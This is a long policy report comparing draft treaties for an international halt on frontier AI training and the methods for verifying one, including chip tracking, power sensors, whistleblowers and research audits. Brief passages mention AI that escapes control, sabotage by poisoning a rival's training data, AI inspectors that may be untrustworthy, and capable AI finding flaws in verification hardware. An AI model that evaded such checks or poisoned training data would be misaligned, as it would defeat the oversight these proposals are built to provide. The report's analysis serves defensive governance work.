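If the United States and China each doubt that the other would stop, a moratorium needs written terms that define stopping and specify what happens if a state cheats. Several researchers have drafted such terms, but no state has signed any of them. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. It contains fifteen articles and a long commentary on them.

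### A halt led by the United States and China

Only the United States and China would have to join at the start. The authors expect their influence to bring in nearly every other country. Taiwan complicates this because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. The authors suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without signing it, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

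Members would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft relies on limits that inspectors can measure. It treats any unauthorised training beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The limits on training are:

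- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** banned for new models.
- **Above 10^23 FLOP:** banned for further training of models that existed before the agreement.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing, and the developer uses only techniques on an approved list.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** free of any oversight.

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP of compute. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make the same amount of compute produce more capable models. They would allow exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

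The draft would let people keep using existing models. This makes the halt much less disruptive, but it is now the most outdated part of the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Amodei reported that AI systems were helping to build their successors. A halt signed now would therefore also need to limit what people do with existing models, and Scher and colleagues had warned that such controls would be more invasive.

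The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which limits what a cheat could do with a cluster small enough to escape registration. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

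Governments would get 120 days to find and register every such cluster. That looks unrealistic, because the authors' own appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones. They expect governments to locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100.

### Making some research illegal

A limit on compute would gradually become less effective if researchers kept finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 in less than six years, and so could 16 unregistered H100s running for two years.

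The draft therefore restricts research into training general-purpose models more efficiently, spreading training across many sites, and improving AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing such work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

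The authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. AI research would also be harder to contain than nuclear weapons research. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and much of what they know is already public. It would also be hard to decide which research to restrict, because a better way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

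### Who would govern, and when the halt would end

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and could adjust the compute limits, the list of approved techniques and the research restrictions. Either country could veto these changes. In an emergency the head could change the limits alone, but only for 30 days. The Council could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members.

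The halt might last for decades. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting it:

- researchers have a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend;
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- governments have strong controls on misuse;
- an internationally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution.

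World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment, but the fifteen articles contain none of them. The halt would end when both governments agreed to end it, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

### A simpler cap and a conditional treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a much shorter draft treaty with the same ban above 10^24 FLOP. It does allow an international agency to lift the cap once the agency has "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. But governments would negotiate the agency's creation only after joining the treaty, so at first there would be no agency to judge the evidence.

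Miotti's treaty would come into force after any two states had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The treaty would also ban possessing and using models above the cap, as well as developing them. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have outlawed it when millions of people were already using it.

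*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require oversight, rather than a halt, above a compute threshold. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models during development. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause the model's development. Until such a finding, the treaty would be close to the mandatory testing on Amodei's scale.

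Governments would give up far less under such a treaty, because companies could continue developing AI until a test went badly. But the treaty would depend much more on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, because those tests require access and security clearance. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American company, and vice versa.

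| Draft | Banned | Oversight starts at | Who decides | How a halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10^24 FLOP; some research | 10^22 FLOP | United States and China, by consensus | Both agree |
| Miotti | Development and use above 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Yearly conference, later an agency | Agency finds that it can build advanced AI safely |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Only models that an institute judges too risky | Threshold left to the institutes | National safety institutes | Institute accepts that the risk has fallen |

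Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulation at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some would let a joint international laboratory train models that nobody else could. One of these would allow only the laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A joint laboratory might make a halt easier to accept because some progress would continue, but its members would have to agree on who could use the results. Scholefield and colleagues decided against exempting such a laboratory.

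### From a question to an air strike

If American intelligence suspected that China was hiding a cluster of 10,000 H100s, under the MIRI draft the United States would first ask China to explain. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer, but the draft sets a shorter deadline because AI develops so quickly. The hidden cluster could pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, but it would need about 19 months to match the compute used to train Grok 4, so diplomacy might have time to work if the United States found the cluster early.

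If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, order China to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

China and the United States could each block an inspection of their own sites, because both sit on the Council, which needs consensus to order one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft's inspections are modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it. A similar rule would be awkward for a council of two, but the draft could let a request from either member go ahead automatically.

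With the Council deadlocked, the United States would have to act alone or with allies. It could restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the Security Council. It could also veto further chip sales to China. As a last resort, the draft authorises what it calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The country that used them would have to:

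- have credible evidence of a violation;
- use no more force than necessary and limit harm to civilians;
- publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop;
- not seize territory or try to change the government.

Other members, including the target, would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an air strike on its territory. The paper cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. It also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies to armed attacks, and training a model is not obviously one.

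Destroying or confiscating a violator's chips does have one clear advantage over resuming AI development in response, which is that it would not restart the race.

### Outsiders and members that leave

States that stayed out would still face much of the same pressure. Members could not normally sell them AI chips or chip-making machines. Even sales of ordinary processors would need authorisation if the processors were made with a process of 28 nanometres or better, as modern smartphone chips are. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, although the authors suggest members could withdraw this access too. An outsider that tried to build superintelligence would be subject to Protective Actions.

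Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a member could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A small country might comply, but the United States or China would leave only if it thought its vital interests were at stake, and it would then be very unlikely to give up its data centres. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

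### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. They expect states to restrain each other through threats instead. If one country tried to build AI that could dominate the others or escape control, its rivals would disable the project. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

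A rival would start with espionage and could then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performed badly. Further steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, missile strikes, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical because a buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal employees could still get at it.

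MAIM could work even if a government did not believe that humans could lose control of AI. President Trump seems unworried by that danger, but he would worry about a Chinese attempt at dominance, and Chinese leaders presumably feel the same about an American one. Each government would hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that the other was likely to sabotage. MAIM also needs no treaty, so the US Senate would not have to vote on it.

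The main weakness of MAIM is that states have not agreed on what would make an AI project intolerable, so each government would judge a rival's project for itself and might be wrong. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is somewhat arbitrary, but both sides would know when they had crossed it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce the risk of misjudgment with clearly communicated steps of escalation, inspections, and data centres far from cities. Several of these measures would themselves need some kind of agreement.

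Barnett and Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them. Each side would also have to act quickly, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. The owner could then copy the weights elsewhere, and an attack on the building would come too late.

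*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if countries learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Threats to bomb data centres would do little to reduce that risk.

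Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already exists. Yet in 2026 American companies were still training ever larger models in data centres at publicly known locations, apparently without much fear of attack. Perhaps no project had come close enough to dominance to provoke an attack, in which case the theory is untested.

Like MAIM, the MIRI draft would rely on threats of sabotage and force for enforcement between the United States and China, because either country could block the Executive Council. The draft adds a known limit, a chance for each side to explain itself, and much better information about what the other side is doing.

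### What governments would get for joining

Members could own AI chips, buy more and run existing models, whereas outsiders could not count on any of this. Most countries have little prospect of building superintelligence themselves, so they would gain more by joining than they would give up.

China would benefit from the draft agreement because members could normally sell AI chips to each other, which would undo the American export controls on those chips. The United States could still veto sales of chipmaking machines, and the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world produced each year. A strict limit could preserve the American lead in AI compute for a long time, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to seek a larger share of new chips before signing.

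The United States would gain less from Scher and colleagues' agreement. They concede that the country would give up its technological lead and that the agreement would impose costs on its industry and financial markets. In return, the United States would get assurance that China had stopped. The value of that assurance would depend heavily on whether the president feared superintelligence.

To compensate chip owners, governments could buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them to monitored facilities. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, which a large government could afford. But investors value AI companies mainly for their future products, and the draft offers no compensation for losing those. For researchers who lost their jobs, the proposal cites a centre that has given former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work since 1994, though AI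 researchers would probably cost far more to employ.

Security guarantees are the least developed incentive. Scher and colleagues mention security as a possible benefit of membership, but no article of their draft agreement commits members to defend one another. A country that feared a neighbour's military AI might want the kind of protection South Korea had when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

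Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. In one proposal they describe, an international organisation would certify countries that enforced common AI standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on countries that stayed outside it. The certification scheme would work well only if the large markets took part, since few countries would change their policy to keep selling AI products to small ones.

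### Objections and replies

The most common objection to a halt is that countries that don't join will race ahead. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if they did not enforce it elsewhere. They argue that the two countries could enforce it elsewhere because only a few companies make advanced chips. This argument is convincing for the first few years, but less so if algorithms keep improving despite the research ban or if a country outside the pact builds its own chip industry.

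Another worry is that a halt with no agreed exit could become permanent. The authors accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they answer that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can always shorten it. However, both governments would have to agree to shorten it, and a country that was content with the existing balance could refuse indefinitely. The agreement would be easier to sign if the halt expired after a fixed period unless both sides renewed it, but each side would then have a reason to prepare for a race as the deadline approached.

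Critics also fear that enforcement could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states would consider force against a superintelligence project with or without a treaty, and that clear rules would make a misunderstanding less likely. That reply is reasonable if leaders already believe that superintelligence would threaten their survival. If they don't, the agreement might give a government a legal excuse for an attack it wanted to make anyway. The ban on seizing territory reduces that danger, but the Council would review an attack only afterwards, and the attacker might have a veto.

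A body that tracks the world's AI chips and vets AI research would have great power. The authors acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse it, but they think the alternative is worse because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They also note that the Technical Body could do little without American and Chinese consent. This safeguard would not protect other countries from the United States and China. Other members would have no vote on the limits that bound them, much as the 1963 nuclear test ban was harder on newcomers than on countries that already had nuclear weapons.

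Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for an agreement is missing, and repeated this in a conference version with the same title in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). A reader commenting on a summary by the Existential Risk Observatory, which developed the conditional treaty, compared the problem to climate policy, where large polluters have resisted costs they considered disproportionate. The two countries that would give up the most under an AI agreement are also strategic rivals.

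MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, replies that it is often true that governments lack the will for a policy, "right up until it suddenly isn't." A crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change their minds. This fits the theories of sudden policy change, but it could be said of almost any unpopular proposal. The draft would at least give governments a text to use if that happened.

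MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. In the first stage of its suggested path, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and would start tracking their own chips. In the second, they would set up secure communication channels and warn each other of major training runs. The incident channel that the White House announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the summit's announced results did not include the first-stage promise about cyberattacks. The two governments would not negotiate limits on training until the third stage, so they could complete the first two without slowing AI.

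## How compliance with an AI moratorium would be verified

If the United States and China agreed to halt AI training above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this problem into four claims. Owners of large numbers of AI chips would declare, in confidence, where the chips are and what they compute. Inspectors would then check that:

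- the declared computing happened as described;
- it complied with the rules;
- the declared chips did nothing else of any size;
- there are no large undeclared sites.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the claim inspectors are worst at checking. If they would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but find a hidden site only 40% of the time, it will build a hidden site. Checking the same claim with several independent methods helps a lot, because three methods that each had a 40% chance of finding the site would together have a 78% chance. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

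These verification layers were designed for computing that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand chips running for three months would do roughly 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. A moratorium with such a low limit would need checks that can detect smaller amounts of computing.

### From the factory to the data centre

Inspectors would find it easier to track AI chips than to search for the buildings that hold them. Aaron Scher of MIRI and Lisa Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and that governments could halt production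 altogether if tracking failed, because there are so few suppliers.

The factory would register each chip's serial number, and later owners would update the record until the chip was scrapped. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, check serial numbers, install cameras and watch the exits. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1,000 chips had disappeared from a site that declared 100,000, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Inspectors would learn where the chips were and who owned them, but not what they were computing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry could be running in under a year and joint monitoring of the exits in under two, because neither needs new technology. Persuading governments to let foreign inspectors in is the harder task.

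Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which limits how far away it can be. Inspectors would learn only its approximate position and would not have to enter the building. But the chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from the most capable governments and estimate that a trustworthy version would take two to four years.

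Tracking new chips does not account for chips that owners already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to a particular company. They think investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources.

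### How small a hidden site matters?

A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but in training it might average only 40% of that. Sixteen of them would therefore do:

16 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day

At that rate they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand chips would need 29 days. With lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient software, a chip might do 10^15 useful operations a second, which would cut the five years to two and the 29 days to 12.

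The table extends the calculation to other sizes and shows what Koopmanschap and Barten expect an outside observer to see if the owner makes no special effort to hide the site.

| H100-class chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 5 years | 2,500 years | Practically nothing |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 400 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
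| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 40 years | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 4 years | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 5 months | A huge industrial site |

Satellites can find sites of about 10,000 chips or more fairly reliably because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but that building would need cooling towers normally found on much larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test of one computer program that looked for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. That is very little data, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records have a similar limit. A 10 MW load stands out to the power company, though cryptocurrency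 mines and paper mills also use power steadily, and a 0.1 MW load is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary businesses.

For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the most worrying hidden site has around 1,000 chips. It could exceed the limit within a month, yet it might look like a hotel from above. Under MIRI's draft, a government could take almost a week just to answer a question about a suspected site, so inspectors would have to become suspicious within about three weeks of the start of training. They would have much longer if the aim were only to stop anyone from matching the frontier. A site with 1,000 chips would then be nearly harmless, and even one with 10,000 would need four years to match it. A low limit protects better against dangerous models that need little compute, but it is far harder to verify.

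Inspections could greatly slow forbidden training runs even if they missed some small sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to make such a run take more than 100 times as long, which would happen if a violator had to use fewer than 1,000 chips instead of 100,000.

Verification is harder if a government hides its violations carefully. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. It could put the chips underground, power them with a reactor built for a warship, or divide a training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 chips spread across 20 sites, with each site using about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government that badly wanted the result would pay. This is another reason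 to track the chips themselves, so that a government can't obtain that many without being noticed.

### Checking what the declared chips are doing

The surest way to verify that a chip isn't training a model is to cut its power. Inspectors could use a meter to confirm from outside that the power is off, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could do this within a year. But MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training. That is difficult because both use the same basic arithmetic.

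Inspectors could verify compliance by auditing how data centres use their chips. Each operator would log all the work its chips did. Inspectors would confirm that the logged work was real, add it up, and compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. The operator would pass if the unaccounted-for capacity was too small for a forbidden training run.

At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 1% could conceal the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Even honest operators would have trouble matching their logs to the computation their chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run logged as 10^25 FLOP might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could use that gap to hide other work.

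Inspectors could check the log by repeating a random part of the computation it records. The operator would hand over saved copies of the model from two points in its training, with the code and data used in between. Inspectors would rerun the training from the earlier copy and see whether they arrived at the later one. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted to keep the model from being stolen. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting government would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected government would guard the room around them and control what information left it. In principle the inspectors would learn only whether the log was accurate. The main weakness is that someone might invent a log that passes the test without doing the computation it describes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method needs one to five years of development.

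Checking samples of the log would not reveal computing that the operator had left out of it. Baker and colleagues propose three technical layers that could:

- **Security features inside the chip.** The chip would run only approved system software, which would sign a record of the code and data it used. This could give the most exact account of any method and, if it worked, need not show inspectors the model itself.
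- **Network taps.** Separate devices would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a secure computer would compare it with the log.
- **Physical sensors.** Instruments would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and inspectors would look for more activity than the logged work required.

Relying on the chip is risky because the inspected government physically possesses it and may even have designed it. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. If existing AI chips proved insecure, owners might have to replace them, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

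Taps and sensors can be much simpler than AI chips, so both governments could examine their designs. Technicians could also attach many of them to chips already in use. However, the best taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chip, and a tap is useless if the data are encrypted and nobody shares the key. Sensors measure a chip only from the outside, so inferences about its activity have a margin of error. Reducing that error might require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Each device could also contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage, a particular risk between rivals whose inspectors might already learn too much.

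*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides have to trust. This method would give inspectors raw evidence of how the cluster was used, but it does not address undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about a cruder method. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot can answer questions using a much smaller group of chips that sends out little more than text. Technicians could therefore divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under a year, though it would interfere with models that produce images or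 video, and better methods of distributed training could make it ineffective.

It also works better with a high limit than a low one. A group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months. Under MIRI's limit, inspectors would need smaller groups or an additional check on each group.

Inspectors could also learn to recognise permitted work by its power use. They would read the code once, record how much electricity the chips used while running it, and return only if the pattern changed. Without that first inspection, a cheat could quite easily disguise training as inference. If training normally used 40% of a chip's capacity and inference 20%, the cheat could slow the training to 20% and wait twice as long. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take less than two years. The inspectors would see valuable secrets, so they might have to live on site for a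 while with limited contact with home.

### People who could reveal a violation

The three remaining layers rely on people, and governments could start using them soon. Employees could report a violation confidentially. Baker and colleagues would have all employees regularly meet inspectors in person, so that an employer could not easily tell who had talked, and would perhaps reward those who report violations. Scher and Thiergart would also offer them asylum. Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages or recruit sources without the other government's permission, but they may be reluctant to share their evidence.

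These methods can uncover hidden sites, false logs and secret research, so they also make tampering with a chip or sensor riskier. To protect unrelated secrets, the two governments could agree in advance on what inspectors may ask.

The effectiveness of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 95% when 300 people know and 18% when 20 know. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited more than 1,250 to its Gemini models, which suggests that many people would know about a large violation. But this calculation assumes that people decide independently, and a government that watches its scientists closely can frighten all of them at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people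 and stayed largely hidden for more than a decade.

### Why it is not enough to control chips

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a developer will need 1/27 as much after three years. The 16 chips that take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP today could then produce an equally capable model in 67 days. After five years, they could do it in about a week.

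Inspectors could lower the limits as methods improve, but they would soon be looking for clusters too small to find. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. If a cheater had access to both the newest chips and the newest methods, the electricity needed for a given capability would fall almost fivefold a year. A project that needed 10 MW would need only about 2 MW a year later, well below the size satellites can find reliably.

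Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. A similar discovery during a moratorium could undermine a limit that had seemed safe for another two years. The draft therefore restricts some research as well as training, so somebody would have to verify what researchers are working on.

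### Checking what researchers are working on

When a few people test an idea, most of the signs that reveal a data centre are absent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers could have produced around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, so a secret researcher might not need to hide any chips.

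Two features of AI research would help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so people running a secret project would eventually want more compute to find out which of their ideas were useful. Also, few people can advance the frontier, and most of them would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, an efficiency gain that now takes one year would take at least ten. Proportional slowing is a big assumption, because the people who carried on might be unusually talented or have government support.

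Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce research limits, though five of them aren't really verification. Eight target secret projects, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as AI companies and university laboratories, which might have to register research plans, submit papers before publication, or accept a resident auditor, as every American nuclear power plant has since 1978. Five check what declared chips are doing, and the last three are meant to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

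Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most promising of these methods for detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for paying whistleblowers. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would have no comparable stream of fines, so governments would have to fund the rewards.

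Scher prefers automated checks for declared organisations. A computer program would read a company's code and experiment records and alert human inspectors only if it found forbidden research. Another would examine what people were asking AI models to do. Either could protect trade secrets better than a human auditor, but a company might trick the program or run it on only part of its code. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the checks covered everything.

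Scher also gives a high rating to reviewing the methods used in permitted training on monitored chips. A secret project might invent a better algorithm on eight chips, but it would probably want thousands of chips to exploit it. If inspectors saw an unfamiliar method in a declared training run, they would have evidence that someone had broken the research rules. This check would not stop the project from using the algorithm on a hidden cluster.

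Some of the other mechanisms are much weaker. Employees could sign statements that their company was obeying the rules, but this inexpensive measure would barely slow down a determined cheat. Scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening people, and Scher includes them mainly because their results might justify further investigation. Scher's ranking is informal and weighs costs against benefits without testing any of the methods. Several of the methods could also be abused. For example, a government that monitors scientists' computers for forbidden AI research could use the same software to find dissidents.

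Scher still considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A covert project could use one to test ideas and to run AI models that generate new ones. Verifying research therefore depends partly on searching for hidden chips, even though it is needed because limits on chips aren't enough.

### What governments could use now

The estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart and assume that governments strongly support the work.

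| Method | What inspectors would see | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and serial-number checks | Where chips are and who owns them | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | The outside of buildings | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees reveal | Under 1 year |
| Cutting the power | Whether chips are running | Under 1 year |
| Restricted connections between groups of chips | Cables and network equipment | Under 1 year |
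| Recognising permitted work by its power use | Code, for a short time | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | Approximate location | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of the log | Ideally, only whether it is accurate | 1–5 years |
| A sealed processor that monitors each chip | Only what the parties agree on | 2–5 years |

The sealed processor is the most flexible of these. It would sit beside an AI chip in a case that destroyed the chip if anyone opened it, and the parties could change what it checked as their rules changed. It could also remove the need to know where a chip was. Technicians could fit some versions to existing chips, but they would have to find the chips first.

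The figures in the table date from November 2024, and each period is counted from when serious work starts. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed had received little or no attention. A few million dollars had gone into sealed processors and similar devices. In April 2026, Ansari found that proposals for international agreements still relied on chip metering, proof of training and other tools that nobody had developed to the standard a treaty would need.

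Governments can compensate for some of the missing verification technology by giving inspectors more access. If inspectors can walk through a data centre and read the code, its chips don't need to be perfectly secure. A moratorium that began in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors, cameras, power switches and informants, and governments would have to accept the loss of secrecy until better tools were ready. Baker and colleagues are more confident about the long run. They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, though most are untested.

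### AI that speeds up AI research

Fewer people have to keep a secret as AI takes over their work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Scher and Thiergart warn that automated research could also make algorithms improve faster than they have so far.

If efficiency improved twice as fast as its historical average, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. The 16 chips would then reach the 67-day mark after a year and a half instead of three years. This is only an illustration, because researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow automated research, but inspectors would be unwise to rely on the historical average.

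A secret AI project needs both compute and rare experts until AI can do most of the research. After that, Scher writes, it needs only compute. A government could run copies of a capable model on a small hidden cluster, with few human researchers to recruit, interview or persuade to defect. People would still have to build the site and give the orders. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them, but a government breaking the moratorium could remove that behaviour, and the people who removed it might be the only remaining potential informants.

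An AI inspector could also examine a rival's code, report only whether the code broke the rules, and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human auditor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such systems need one to four years of development. Both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, however, and a system capable enough for the job might be untrustworthy. AI systems that do research would also be easier to monitor than human researchers, since recording everything they do raises fewer legal and moral objections.

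Speed could be the larger problem, because sealed processors and secure chips take years to design and install, while a highly capable AI might find flaws in them within months. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design verification today that would withstand superintelligence. They still see a point in the work, because a moratorium that began early enough would be meant to prevent such a system from being built.

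### Models that anyone can download

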